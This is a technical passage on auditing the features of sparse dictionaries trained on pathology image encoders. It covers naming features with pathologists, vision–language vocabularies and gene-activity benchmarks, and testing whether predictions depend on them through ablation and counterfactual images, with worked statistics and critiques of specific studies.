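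For yes-or-no questions, raw agreement can be deceptively high. Suppose two readers each answer "yes, one pattern" for 90 per cent of panels, without looking at them. They will still agree on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. Cohen's κ corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

An observed agreement of 86 per cent would then give a κ of only 0.22. Control panels also help here because they add cases where the right answer is "no".

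The auditor can also give the finished name and 20 new patches to a pathologist who took no part in the naming, and ask which patches activate the feature. Few studies run this test. If half of the patches activate it, someone who guesses each one at random has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right. The test exposes names such as "tumour" that are true of the panel but too vague to pick out the feature.

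### The Histoscope study

*Histoscope* comes closest to such a study on tissue. Each of its colorectal patches has a diagnostic class, and the tool ranks features by how selective they are for one class, using a score called AUPRC. To compute it, the program sorts all patches by the feature's activation, from highest to lowest, and moves down the list, recording precision (the share of patches so far that belong to the class) and recall (the share of the class found so far) at each point. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. A feature that ranks every patch of the class above all others scores 1, and a feature unrelated to the class scores about the share of patches in that class.

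Two pathologists, blinded, then judged panels for features that the tool had labelled monosemantic or polysemantic.

| Tool's label | Pathologists saw one pattern | Pathologists did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monosemantic | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Polysemantic | 32 | 6 | 38 |
| Total | 82 | 6 | 88 |

If the pathologists were right, all 50 features that the tool labelled "monosemantic" had a single meaning (100 per cent precision). But the tool identified only 50 of the 82 features with a single meaning (61 per cent recall), and its "polysemantic" label was right for only 6 of 38 features. Overall, the tool agreed with the pathologists on 56 of 88 features (64 per cent), whereas a program that called every feature monosemantic would have agreed on 82 (93 per cent).

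Pathologists confirmed all 50 features labelled monosemantic, but the true confirmation rate could be lower. If it were 92.9 per cent, 50 confirmations in a row would still happen 2.5 per cent of the time (0.929^50 ≈ 0.025), so the exact 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 92.9 to 100 per cent. That range just includes the 93 per cent of features that pathologists confirmed across both groups. The label probably has some value, though. If the six rejected features had been scattered at random among the 88, all six would have landed in the polysemantic group only about 0.5 per cent of the time.

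The abstract reports that pathologists judged 82 per cent of panels monosemantic overall, but its own counts give 93 per cent, and it does not explain the difference. The figures would agree if there were 100 panels in total and the pathologists rejected all 12 that belonged to neither group, as they should if those were controls. The overall figure may instead count each pathologist's answers separately. Whether there were controls matters, because without them nobody can tell how readily these two pathologists would see a pattern in any panel. Outsiders can't settle this from the download page, because mnhcorp states that the repository does not contain the pathologists' responses.

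The 88 features are also less than 0.2 per cent of the 49,152 in the dictionary. Unless they were a random sample, the high confirmation rate may not hold for the rest.

### Why selectivity for a diagnosis is a poor test

Most of the 32 features that the tool wrongly called polysemantic showed morphology that occurs in several diagnostic classes. This is expected, because mucin, necrosis and lymphocytes each appear in several colorectal diagnoses. Suppose a feature responds only to mucin, and 400 of its 1,000 active patches come from one class and 300 from each of two others. Its precision for the best class is only 40 per cent, so it looks polysemantic, although any pathologist could name it at once.

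The opposite error is also possible, because a single class such as high-grade carcinoma contains sheets of cells, necrosis and distorted glands. A feature that responds to both necrosis and distorted glands can be highly selective for the class and still have two meanings. A feature that responds to a shade of pink can also be highly selective for the class if most of its slides came from one laboratory. No such feature appeared among the 50 in the Histoscope study, but a sample of 50 well-chosen features isn't enough to rule them out.

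A feature can be statistically typical of a disease without showing a pattern that specialists recognise as specific to it. In the blood-cell study, Dasdelen and colleagues compared two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia and asked experts to judge the 50 features most typical of each. The experts recognised a disease-specific pattern in 32 of the 50 features for the subtype with a CBFB::MYH11 gene fusion, but in only 10 of the 50 for the subtype with PML::RARA.

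### Watching one feature change

Kim and colleagues named PICASSO's features in sessions with two board-certified pathologists. The pathologists first looked at the patches that most strongly activated each feature and described the dominant pattern in standard terms, such as "dense lymphocytes" or "glandular structures".

For subtler features they used Emb2Img, an image generator that turns an embedding back into a realistic patch. The program raises the activation of one feature in steps, keeps the others fixed, and generates a picture at each step. If the feature stands for lymphocytes, the pictures show more and more lymphocytes. In a static panel where every patch shows tumour glands surrounded by fibrous tissue, a pathologist can't tell whether the feature responds to the glands, the fibrous tissue or both. The generated series can suggest an answer, as it did for two lung cancer features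 that looked much alike in real patches. Raising one feature changed the glands and surrounding tissue together, while raising the other mainly changed the cells lining the glands.

But the pictures come from a second neural network, Emb2Img, which has its own biases. It learned from real tissue, where lymphocytes and certain kinds of stroma tend to occur together, so it may draw both when only one has increased. Pushing an activation far above its normal range also produces embeddings unlike those of any real patch, so the generator has to extrapolate.

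The protocol is a weak test of the names. Kim and colleagues report no blinding, control panels or agreement figures. The pathologists who annotated the features also co-wrote the study. That is normal for exploratory work, and their labels may well be right, but an outside auditor would want to repeat the exercise with readers who have no stake in the result.

Different features can also share a name. A heatmap in the study compares 14 cancer types and has 15 row labels. "Tumor with fibrosis", "tumor in cribriform pattern" and "glandular tumor" each appear twice. The features in each pair may be fragments of one pattern, or they may differ in a way that matters, such as stain, and the names don't show which. An audit should report each feature's number along with its name.

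Kim and colleagues also started with a name, "lymphocytes", and looked for the features that matched it. An existing program had marked which of 100,000 patches contained lymphocytes. They trained a simple model to predict this mark from the activations, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and used Emb2Img to check the features with nonzero weights. This method is quick, but the result depends on the strength of the penalty. Kim and colleagues report ten lymphocyte features in their results section but five in their methods section.

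### Starting from pathologists' outlines

The prostate grading system goes further and adjusts the dictionary to fit names that pathologists already agree on. Zafeiriou and colleagues used 1,015 small tissue cores on which panels of three pathologists had outlined nine growth patterns. They first trained the dictionary without labels, then trained it further on 812 of the cores to also predict, from the activations, the fraction of the three pathologists who had marked each pattern in each square of tissue.

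Every feature had a gate for every pattern, and a penalty pushed the gates shut. A feature received a pattern's name if its gate for that pattern was still more than half open at the end. Of the 2,048 features, 69 received names this way. Three of the nine patterns (glomeruloid glands, compressed or angular glands, and single cells) got no usable set of features, because at least two pathologists had marked each of them in at most 1,362 squares. The other six patterns had at least 3,956 such squares each.

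The system maps a pattern by adding up the scaled activations of its named features in each square. Zafeiriou and colleagues scored the maps against squares that at least two of three pathologists had marked. They scored each map against a panel of pathologists that its dictionary had not learned from, which keeps one panel's habits from inflating the score.

They also repeated the alignment seven times because dictionaries differ between training runs. Four repeats started from the same dictionary, and three started from separately trained dictionaries.

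| Pattern | Named features | AUROC of the map | Range over seven runs | Features that match their own pattern best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cords | 15 | 0.949 | 0.947–0.950 | 14 of 15 |
| Solid groups | 12 | 0.943 | 0.938–0.946 | 3 of 12 |
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 0.921 | 0.919–0.924 | 16 of 16 |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 0.899 | 0.898–0.900 | 20 of 24 |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 0.759 | 0.759–0.763 | 10 of 17 |
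| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 0.719 | 0.719–0.860 | 1 of 5 |

Five of the six maps changed little between runs, even when the underlying dictionary was new. This is encouraging for anyone worried about unstable features, but the same outlines guided every run, so some of the stability comes from the labels. These results don't show that an unsupervised dictionary would produce a cribriform feature each time.

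Comedonecrosis, in which the cells at the centre of a tumour nest have died, is the exception. Its published score of 0.719 is the lowest of the seven runs, and the highest is 0.860. An auditor who trained only once could have called the map poor or fairly good, depending on which run they got. Comedonecrosis also has only five named features, and four of them match some other pattern better.

The row for solid groups shows why accuracy is a poor test of feature names. The map finds solid groups very well, yet only 3 of its 12 features match solid groups better than any other pattern. Solid groups and comedonecrosis share most of their features with cords, because pathologists tend to outline these patterns in the same tissue. A feature that responds to cords will therefore help to find solid groups even if it matches cords better.

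All three belong to Gleason pattern 5. "Pattern 5" is a less informative name than "comedonecrosis", but the evidence for it is much stronger. Zafeiriou and colleagues combined the three maps and tested the result on 101 cores not used in training. The AUROC was between 0.846 and 0.919, depending on which of six pathologists served as the reference.

### Matching against a written vocabulary

Both approaches take pathologists' time, and a dictionary may have tens of thousands of features. Lazard and colleagues tried to automate the naming with SCOPE, which relies on a vision–language model. The model places images and written terms in the same space, so a patch with clear cytoplasm should lie near the words "clear cytoplasm". To build the vocabulary, they took captions from about a million pathology images, many of them from teaching videos, extracted the noun phrases, and used a language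 model to remove diagnoses and other terms that don't describe something visible. After they merged duplicates, 989 terms remained.

The obvious way to name an image is dense matching, which measures its similarity to every term. This works badly because related terms lie close together. A patch with clear cytoplasm also scores highly for vacuoles, halos and fat droplets. Sparse matching makes the terms compete instead. If $\mathbf{z}$ is the embedding and $\mathbf{t}_j$ the direction of term $j$, the program looks for weights $w_j$ that make the following as small as possible:

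$$\Big\lVert \mathbf{z} - \sum_{j=1}^{989} w_j\,\mathbf{t}_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{989} w_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

The second part penalizes every term used, so "vacuole" drops out if it adds little once "clear cytoplasm" has accounted for most of the embedding. Lazard and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that about 25 terms remained. SCOPE does this once per slide, on the pooled embedding, and multiplies each weight by the classifier's response to that term. A language model then turns the top terms for a diagnostic class into a short description.

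They tested the descriptions on 11 classes with well-known morphology, such as clear-cell kidney cancer. A language model scored each description against a reference that pathologists had checked. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match.

| Way of choosing terms | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Random terms | 0.09 |
| Dense matching, patch by patch | 0.11 |
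| The 25 most similar terms per patch | 0.31 |
| Sparse matching, patch by patch | 0.47 |
| Sparse matching on the pooled slide (SCOPE) | 0.50 |

Dense matching was no better than random terms, and the two sparse methods did not differ significantly. The automatic scores seem trustworthy enough for this comparison, since they correlated at 0.87 with a pathologist's grades on 47 descriptions.

A score of 0.50 still means that much of each description is wrong or missing. In one case, SCOPE described HPV-positive head and neck cancer as resembling basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, with surface crusting. It had detected the small dark tumour cells and dense lymphocytes, both of which fit HPV, but described them in terms from the wrong organ. The reviewing pathologist found that this kind of error was the most common. Some of these errors arise because the vision–language model gives almost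 the same embedding to "clear nucleus" and "corp rond", a type of abnormal skin cell.

The vocabulary also limits the method. Expanding it from 989 to 3,346 terms made no significant difference, but adding the terms that were missing for a class raised the average score by 5 points and the liver cancer score by 22. Gaps in the vocabulary are easy to overlook because the method still describes the tissue with whatever terms it has.

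The choice of vision–language model mattered even more. Switching to CONCH, one of the strongest encoders for clinical prediction, reduced the score from 0.50 to 0.22. The classifiers still worked well, so accurate predictions don't guarantee good names.

UNI and Virchow2 have no text encoder, so an auditor can't match their features to words directly. The auditor can instead pass the patches that activate a feature most strongly through a vision–language model and collect the terms it outputs. Given the error rate, these terms belong on the list of candidates that readers see after writing down their own.

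### Checking names against gene activity

All these methods depend on someone's description of an image. Spatial transcriptomics, which maps gene activity, offers an independent check. If a feature represents plasma cells, it should be active where plasma-cell genes are active.

Kim and colleagues looked for such links after naming their features. In lymph nodes from four patients with breast cancer, the feature they had named for tumour cells correlated most strongly (0.49) with PIGR, a gene typical of epithelial cells. This supports the name, but the test was lenient because they searched many genes for the best match, and some gene will always match best. In a stricter test, researchers would choose the genes before looking at the correlations.

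Vilars and colleagues did so in BioScore, a benchmark from November 2026. They assembled 52 cell identities from published marker genes, such as plasma cells, defined by the genes MZB1, JCHAIN and SDC1. In 27 tissue sections from 13 organs, they mapped where all of an identity's markers were more active than usual, and a pathologist checked that the maps made sense on the stained slides. The team then trained dictionaries for 11 encoders and sorted each encoder's features by direction into 3,000 groups, so that encoders with larger dictionaries would not get more chances to match.

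A group $g$ gets credit for following identity $s$ and loses credit for following others. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between two maps. Some overlap is innocent, because plasma cells and B cells often sit side by side. If the group followed only $s$, its correlation with another identity $s'$ should be about $\rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)$. The penalty $U$ counts only what exceeds this:

$$Q(g,s) = \rho(g,s) - 3\,U(g,s), \qquad U(g,s) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s'} \max\big(0,\ \rho(g,s') - \rho(s,s')\,\rho(g,s)\big)^2}$$

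Here $n$ is the number of other identities in the comparison. Suppose a group correlates at 0.6 with plasma cells, and the maps of plasma cells and B cells correlate at 0.5. The group should then correlate with B cells at about 0.3. If it actually correlates at 0.4, the excess is 0.1. With 51 identities in the comparison and no other excess, $U$ is 0.014 and the group's quality falls from 0.60 to 0.56.

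The penalty is important for naming. Without it, the 52 identities matched only 34 to 43 different groups, so some groups would have received several names. With it, they matched 46 to 51.

The eight pathology encoders scored between 0.299 and 0.371, and three encoders trained on everyday images scored between 0.214 and 0.232. Even the higher scores are modest, and they average over large differences between cell types. Virchow, UNI and another pathology encoder had groups whose correlation with the hormone-producing islets of the pancreas was 0.66 to 0.71. For mast cells, CD56+ natural killer cells, cDC1 dendritic cells and iNOS+ macrophages, the average correlation for pathology encoders was only 0.02 to 0.04. Vilars and colleagues suspect that many immune cells are too small and scattered to affect the embedding of a whole patch much. Pathologists also usually need special stains to identify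 these cells, so an auditor should be suspicious of any feature named after one of them.

An encoder may hold information about a cell type even when no feature group matches it. Vilars and colleagues also trained supervised probes on the full embeddings, and these tracked cell identities better than the best feature groups did (average correlations of 0.33 to 0.54, against 0.21 to 0.37). For T cells and B cells, the probes did clearly better on pathology encoders than on general-purpose ones, while the feature groups did not. The embeddings contained the information, but the dictionary had spread it over several groups.

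Checking names against gene activity also has limits. Fibroblasts and liver cells are missing from the benchmark because the assays did not measure their main markers. One published signature for mesothelium, the lining of body cavities, was active in ovarian cancer instead, so the researchers dropped it. Gene activity identifies cells but not how they are arranged, so names for architectural patterns still depend on pathologists. For example, no marker gene distinguishes a cribriform gland from a fused one when the same kind of tumour cell forms both.

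### Features without an accepted name

Most features never get a name. In the prostate system, 1,979 of 2,048 remain unnamed, and these account for more than half of the total activation in tumour tissue. Some may be accidents of one training run or respond to stain and scanner. Others may show real morphology that pathologists have no word for, perhaps because nobody needed one for diagnosis.

Forcing a name onto a feature that has no clear name makes an unknown look familiar. Readers need to be able to answer "no common pattern" or "a common pattern that I can't name". If they choose the second answer, they can add a plain description, such as "elongated nuclei in parallel, pale background, 13 of 16 patches", which another pathologist can check as easily as a formal term. The feature deserves a closer look if it recurs in separately trained dictionaries and appears in tissue from several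 hospitals. If it appears in only one run or at one hospital, it probably doesn't describe disease.

An audit should also report how much of the model's input the named features cover, because the number of features alone can make the audit seem more thorough than it is. In one case, the 69 features identified account for about 42 per cent of the activation in tumour tissue.

### When pathologists disagree

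Suppose a feature detects a pattern without error, and two pathologists each judge correctly whether the pattern is present 85 per cent of the time, making independent mistakes. The feature will agree with each pathologist on 85 per cent of patches, and the pathologists will agree with each other on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 per cent. An auditor who expected 95 per cent agreement would reject the feature even though it makes no errors. A fair test compares the feature's agreement with the pathologists to their agreement with each other on the same patches.

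The map for poorly formed and fused glands may be an example of this. Its AUROC of 0.759 hardly changed over seven runs, so unstable training does not explain the score. These glands lie near the boundary between patterns 3 and 4, and Zafeiriou and colleagues note that experts often disagree near such boundaries. Either the features or the outlines may be vague, and we can't tell which from the score.

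A majority vote on a feature's name discards useful evidence about how readers disagreed. Zafeiriou and colleagues trained on the fraction of readers who marked each square, and feature names can likewise include how many readers chose them. "Cribriform, three of three readers" and "cribriform, two of three, one fused" are different findings. Showing readers some panels twice, a few weeks apart, helps explain their disagreements. If each reader repeats their earlier answer, they probably see the same thing but use different words for it, which a discussion of definitions can resolve. If individual readers change their answers, the panel is ambiguous, and choosing another name won't resolve the disagreement.

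## Testing whether a prediction depends on a named feature

A task model may ignore a feature even if every pathologist gives it the same name. To check whether the model uses a feature, an auditor removes it from the embedding, runs the model again and compares the two predictions. This procedure, called ablation, tests what Innani and colleagues call causal validity. The auditor can run a similar test by editing the image to create a counterfactual.

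### What removal does to a score

For a task model that computes a weighted sum, the effect of a removal follows directly from the formula. As before, $\mathbf{c}$ holds the model's weights, so a patch scores $s = \mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b$, and the embedding $\mathbf{h}$ is a constant offset plus the active features plus the residual $\mathbf{r}$. Removing feature $j$ means subtracting its term and leaving the rest alone:

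$$\mathbf{h}_{-j} = \mathbf{h} - f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j, \qquad s_{-j} - s = -f_j\,(\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{d}_j)$$

Removing a feature subtracts from the score the feature's activation times the dot product of its direction and the model's weights. If the direction is at right angles to the weights, the dot product is zero, so even a very active feature has no effect on the score.

The patch (1.3, 1.5, 0.5) from the earlier worked example had an activation of 1.98 for lymphocytes and 0.50 for dark stain. An invented task model for inflammation has the weights (0.5, 1, 0.8) and $b = -1.5$. It gives the patch a score of 1.05, which a logistic function turns into a probability of 74 per cent. The dot product of the lymphocyte direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the weights is 1.1, so removing lymphocytes lowers the score by 1.98 × 1.1, or 2.18, and the probability to 24 per cent. Removing dark stain lowers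 the score by 0.40 and the probability to 66 per cent. The model therefore relies mostly on lymphocytes, but also partly on dark stain.

The test is harder for slides because the attention weights also depend on the embeddings. If the weights $a_k$ stayed fixed, the slide's score would change by $-\sum_k a_k f_{kj}\,(\mathbf{c}^{\top}\mathbf{d}_j)$, where $f_{kj}$ is the activation of feature $j$ in patch $k$. In practice, patches that lose the feature may also lose attention, which then shifts to other patches. An auditor can hold the weights fixed to isolate the evidence that the feature supplies, and recompute them to see what the whole model would do.

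Removing features one at a time can also miss a dependence. If a nonlinear model predicts cancer whenever either of two features is present, removing one doesn't change the prediction while the other is active. This is a good reason to remove all the features for a pattern together, particularly since large dictionaries tend to split one pattern across several features.

### Why the residual has to stay

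Some programs remove a feature by setting its activation to zero and rebuilding the embedding from the dictionary, which also discards the residual. In the earlier example, the dictionary dropped the mucin in a patch, and a mucin detector with weights (0.6, −0.8, 0) gave the patch a score of +0.44. If an auditor removes dark stain and rebuilds the embedding, the score drops to −0.48. The entire drop comes from the lost residual, because the detector's weight for stain is zero, but the auditor could mistake it for a heavy dependence on stain. Subtracting the stain term from the original embedding keeps the residual, and the score stays at +0.44.

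Comparing two rebuilt embeddings, one with the feature and one without, avoids this error. But it measures how the task model behaves on rebuilt embeddings, which hospitals don't use. If the task model is nonlinear, removing the feature can affect its predictions differently on the original embeddings.

### What a fair random removal looks like

Any large enough change to an embedding will alter some predictions. The auditor therefore also needs to measure how much the prediction changes after removing a random set of features with no known link to the pattern. This comparison only works if the random set resembles the set of named features.

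Almost any group of highly active features would look important when compared with features picked at random. In the prostate grading system, for example, the 1,979 unnamed features account for about 58 per cent of the activation in tumour tissue, so 34 of them picked at random would account for about 1 per cent. The 34 features named for pattern 4 would account for around 20 per cent if the named features shared their activation evenly.

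Zafeiriou and colleagues drew 20 random sets of features for each Gleason pattern, each with the same number of features as the named set and a similar activation frequency. This is a much better control, but it doesn't account for where the features are active. Two features can be active equally often, one in tumour and the other in connective tissue. Removing the second would hardly affect calls of pattern 4, whatever the model had learned. Matching features on activation strength within tumour tissue would be a stricter control.

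### Removing the named Gleason features

The Gleason system does not use the residual, so the researchers could set the features for one pattern to zero and count how many squares of tissue the network still assigned to that pattern. They ran the random sets on 100 of the 506 test slides.

| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Change in calls, all 506 slides | Change in calls, 100 slides | Range for 20 random sets, 100 slides |
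|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.6% | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −48.7% | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −89.9% | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

For each pattern, removing the named set reduced the calls more than removing any of the 20 random sets. The named set would rank first among the 21 by chance about 5 per cent of the time, so the ranking alone is modest evidence. The size of the gap is far more convincing, since even for pattern 4, removing the named set had more than six times the effect of removing the most damaging random set.

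One of the random sets raised the number of pattern 5 calls by 31 per cent, although nobody had linked its features to pattern 5. Without controls, an auditor might well have reported a change of that size as a finding.

Removing only the five comedonecrosis features eliminated 65 per cent of the pattern 5 calls, which shows that those calls depend on these features. The name "comedonecrosis" doesn't justify concluding that the network relies on dead tumour cells, because four of the five features match some other growth pattern better. For pattern 4, removing the features for poorly formed and fused glands eliminated 33 per cent of the calls, about as many as removing the cribriform features. The two effects add up to more than the 49 per cent eliminated by removing both sets together, partly because the sets share seven features.

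Removing the features for well-formed glands also raised pattern 4 calls by 52 per cent and pattern 5 calls by 19 per cent. Zafeiriou and colleagues suggest that the network assigns a higher pattern to tumour that lacks evidence of pattern 3. A pathologist would reason similarly, since the loss of well-formed glands makes a cancer high-grade. However, a square of well-formed glands with the gland features deleted corresponds to no real tissue, so the network may be handling a strange input badly.

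All these figures are for squares of tissue, but patients receive a Grade Group. Suppose pattern 3 covers 5,000 squares of a biopsy and pattern 4 covers 2,000. The biopsy is Gleason 3 + 4, Grade Group 2, and remains so if half of the pattern 4 squares disappear. If pattern 3 covers 3,000 squares and pattern 4 covers 5,000, losing half of the pattern 4 squares changes the score from 4 + 3 to 3 + 4 and moves the patient from Grade Group 3 to 2. An audit of clinical consequences should rerun the grading rule after each removal and count the patients whose Grade Group changes.

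### The half of pattern 4 that survived

Half the pattern 4 calls remained after the named features were removed, but even those calls may have depended partly on the features. The network makes a call when a probability exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, the network still makes the call when the probability falls from 0.95 to 0.60. Average changes in probability would show such drops. In one region that the researchers display, removing the cribriform features lowered the probability of pattern 4 by 0.61.

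Some of the remaining evidence may be cribriform too. During alignment, the system was penalized for naming more features than it needed, so where two features carried the same information, it may have named only one. The other would stay in the unnamed part of the dictionary and still support the call. Zafeiriou and colleagues also suggest glomeruloid glands as a source of the remaining evidence, since these have no named features.

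To narrow this down, pathologists could review a mix of squares where the call survived and squares where it vanished, without knowing which were which. If they see glomeruloid or cribriform glands in most of the squares where it survived, the set of named features is incomplete. If they disagree with the call much more often in those squares than in the others, the unnamed evidence is suspect. The auditor could then rank the unnamed features by their contribution to the surviving calls, test the top ones in a reader study, and repeat the removal with the enlarged set.

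The reverse test, keeping only the named features and deleting everything else, would show whether those features alone are enough for a call. Until someone runs such tests, auditors can report that named morphology is necessary for about half of the pattern 4 calls, and should mark the rest as unexplained.

### A detector of lymph node metastases

Kim and colleagues used their PICASSO dictionary to audit a model that finds breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes. The training data came from CAMELYON16, a public set of 400 slides from two Dutch hospitals. They ranked the features by applying Integrated Gradients to the activations, using a baseline of zero for every feature, and then switched features off in order, starting with the highest ranked. Switching off the top five changed the prediction to normal for over 80 per cent of 1,000 images that the model had classified as tumour.

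Only 30 features are active in each patch, so disabling five of them is a substantial change. For comparison, Kim and colleagues plotted a curve for features disabled in random order, but its value as a baseline depends on which features they drew from. If they drew from all 40,960, five random picks would include an active feature in only about 0.4 per cent of patches, and the curve would stay flat for any model. A proper control would draw at random from the active features and match them for strength.

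All 1,000 images started as tumour, so the test covered only changes from tumour to normal. A detector may return "normal" whenever an embedding contains little of any feature, so the auditor should check what the model predicts when all activations are zero. It would also help to add the five features to normal patches and see whether the prediction moves towards tumour.

The most influential feature responded to cords and sheets of large cancer cells with enlarged nuclei, which is what a pathologist would look for. The second most influential feature combined cancer cells with lymphocytes, and both increased when the researchers raised it in generated images. Lymphocytes fill healthy lymph nodes, so they are poor evidence of metastasis on their own. Removing this feature removes information about both cell types, so the experiment cannot show whether the prediction depends on the cancer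 cells, the lymphocytes or their combination. Training another dictionary might separate them. Otherwise, an auditor could compare patches that have similar numbers of cancer cells but different numbers of lymphocytes.

### EGFR mutations and hobnail cells

In lung adenocarcinoma, patients with a mutation in the gene EGFR may benefit from drugs called tyrosine kinase inhibitors. Kim and colleagues asked which features a model used to predict this mutation from H&E slides. Two of the top-ranked features showed hobnail cells, which are tumour cells whose tips bulge into the opening of a gland. Across 530 patients, the slide-level activations of these two features correlated with mutation status at 0.189 and 0.330.

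Both correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. When squared, they show that the features account for about 4 and 11 per cent of the variation in mutation status. They also measure how the features relate to the mutation, not how the model uses them. The evidence that the model depends on these features is the Integrated Gradients ranking, and Kim and colleagues don't report a removal test for the EGFR model like the one for metastases. The 530 patients also come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which supplied the training slides for both the dictionary and the mutation model. The correlations could therefore be weaker in other cohorts, and Kim and colleagues call for validation in independent ones.

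They also say, incorrectly, that pathologists had "not previously recognized" an association between hobnail morphology and EGFR status. Ninomiya and colleagues published a study of morphology and EGFR mutations in 2009 that names the hobnail cell type in its title. A literature review, *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected in clinicopathologic features?* (2010), found that EGFR mutations correlated significantly with hobnail cells, a micropapillary pattern and a bronchioloalveolar component (the old term for tumour growing along the walls of the air sacs). It concluded that these features were good predictors of the mutation.

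*EGFR mutation is specific for terminal respiratory unit type adenocarcinoma* (2005) linked the mutation to a subset of lung cancers with a distinct cellular morphology. *Histopathologic characteristics of lung adenocarcinomas with epidermal growth factor receptor mutations* (Shim, Lee and colleagues, 2011) examined 107 resected tumours, half of them mutated. It found that EGFR mutations were associated with micropapillary-predominant tumours and with any amount of lepidic growth, the newer name for growth along the air sacs.

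In *Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset*, Pao, Biggs and colleagues (2023) trained an attention-based model on tissue from 2,099 patients, with an AUROC of 0.870. Pathologists reviewed the 25 patches with the highest attention in each of 49 samples. When hobnail or columnar cells dominated a sample, the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to predict mutant as wild type (unmutated), but this trend was not statistically significant. Hobnail cells would be an unreliable sign on their own, because they also appeared in the combinations most typical of wild-type predictions, for example together with inflammation and some solid growth.

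The researchers used a dictionary trained without mutation labels and found a pattern that pathologists had linked to EGFR years earlier. This agreement makes it more plausible that the model uses real morphology. The feature with the stronger correlation responds to a narrower form of the pattern, with long, tapered protrusions, and that distinction may still be new.

The finding does not rule out other explanations. The 2010 review notes that EGFR mutations are more common in women, people of Asian ethnicity and non-smokers. A model could, for example, gain accuracy by detecting traces of smoking in the surrounding lung, and a correlation between hobnail cells and the mutation would not reveal this. Removing the hobnail features and testing the model separately on smokers and non-smokers would be more informative than the correlation.

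### Adding a pattern

An auditor can also increase a feature instead of removing it. Kim and colleagues ran what they call an in-silico clinical trial, raising the lymphocyte features in the tumour regions of breast cancer slides to imitate a therapy that gives patients more tumour-fighting lymphocytes. A survival model then predicted lower risk for a test group of 76 patients.

The result shows that the survival model responds to lymphocyte features, but it does not show whether the therapy works. Patients whose tumours attract lymphocytes naturally may differ in many other ways from patients who receive them as treatment. The reported p-value of about 10⁻³¹ also looks wrong, because with 76 patients in each group, the published test statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0005.

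Emb2Img turns such edits into pictures. It is a diffusion model, a network that starts with random noise and removes it step by step until an image emerges. The embedding steers every step, and a setting called guidance amplifies its influence, here by a factor of 6.5. This helps the picture match the embedding, but it can also exaggerate the difference between two embeddings.

The task model's prediction is based on the edited embedding, not the generated image, which only helps pathologists understand the edit. An auditor should run the image back through the encoder and check that the resulting embedding is close to the edited one. If it isn't, the image shows a different edit from the one that changed the prediction.

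### Building the change into the image

*CPathOGen* (October 2026) makes the change in the image before giving it to the model, so the auditor doesn't need access to embeddings. The user provides a map of where each of five cell types should lie and 16 numbers that describe the size, shape, texture and colour of the nuclei. The program then generates two images from the same random noise, changing only one of these settings between them, so the images should look much alike apart from that change.

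The researchers trained the generator on 1.4 million breast cancer tiles from 1,114 patients, using automatic cell detection to produce the maps and measurements. For each request, the program generates eight candidate images and picks the one whose detected cells best fit the map. The model under audit isn't used in this choice, so the selection can't favour images that shift its predictions.

The Fréchet Inception Distance between 10,000 generated tiles and 10,000 real ones was 42.9 without the selection step and 36.7 with it. This distance is lower when two collections of images have similar statistics, and it was 16.4 between two sets of real tiles. The generated tissue is plausible but still measurably different from real tissue, and an encoder might react to that difference.

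The controls mostly worked. Across 1,000 requests, the rank correlation between the number of cells requested and the number found was 0.95. The program that counted the cells had also chosen the images, which would inflate the correlation, but two independent programs gave 0.91 and 0.93. Agreement on the number of each cell type was weaker, at 0.61 for the original program and 0.53 for the one independent program that distinguishes types. A request for more immune cells may therefore yield some cells of another type.

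When the researchers moved one nuclear property through five levels, the measured property usually rose in the right order, with a median rank correlation of 1.0 for size, elongation, texture and colour. The smoothness of the nuclear outline was harder to control, and measurements from one program gave a median of only 0.5. A rank correlation measures the order of the levels but not the size of the change, so it can be perfect even if an auditor asks for nuclei 20 per cent larger and gets nuclei 5 per cent larger.

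The study then ran several models on the images. The table gives the results for UNI2-h with a simple classifier that assigns each breast cancer to one of four molecular subtypes. The middle column gives the average share of probability that moved between subtypes.

| Change to the image | Probability moved | Predictions that changed subtype |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear size | 0.260 | 36% |
| Number of immune cells | 0.257 | 36% |
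| Stain brightness | 0.246 | 35% |
| Irregularity of nuclear shape | 0.232 | 34% |
| Mixing of immune and tumour cells | 0.158 | 24% |
| Rotation | 0.109 | 15% |

Stain brightness affected the predicted subtype almost as much as nuclear size did. Rotating the tile changed 15 per cent of the predictions, although the tissue was the same. The classifier classified each tile separately, and averaging over a whole slide would probably reduce this instability.

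*CPathOGen* summarises such results in one ratio, the average response to the four biological changes divided by the average response to stain and rotation. UNI2-h scored 1.28, and every model scored above 1. But the ratio depends on which nuisance changes it includes. UNI2-h's ratio drops to 0.92 when the denominator includes only stain brightness, and the ratios for the other two encoders that the study tested on subtypes also fall below 1. The ratio also depends on the size of each change, and nobody has established that two standard deviations of brightness are comparable to two standard deviations of nuclear size. An auditor is better off reporting each response separately and limiting brightness changes to the range that real laboratories produce.

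### How counterfactuals mislead

Extreme activations cause problems for the task model as well as the image generator, because the task model's output may mean little when its input is unlike anything in its training data. Kim and colleagues, for example, raised lymphocyte features to activations of up to 10. Keeping each activation below, say, the 99th percentile for real patches reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because ordinary activations can still combine in unnatural ways. The auditor can also measure how far each edited embedding lies from its nearest real neighbours and discard the outliers. To remove a feature, the auditor can copy its activation from a similar real patch that lacks the pattern instead of setting it to zero.

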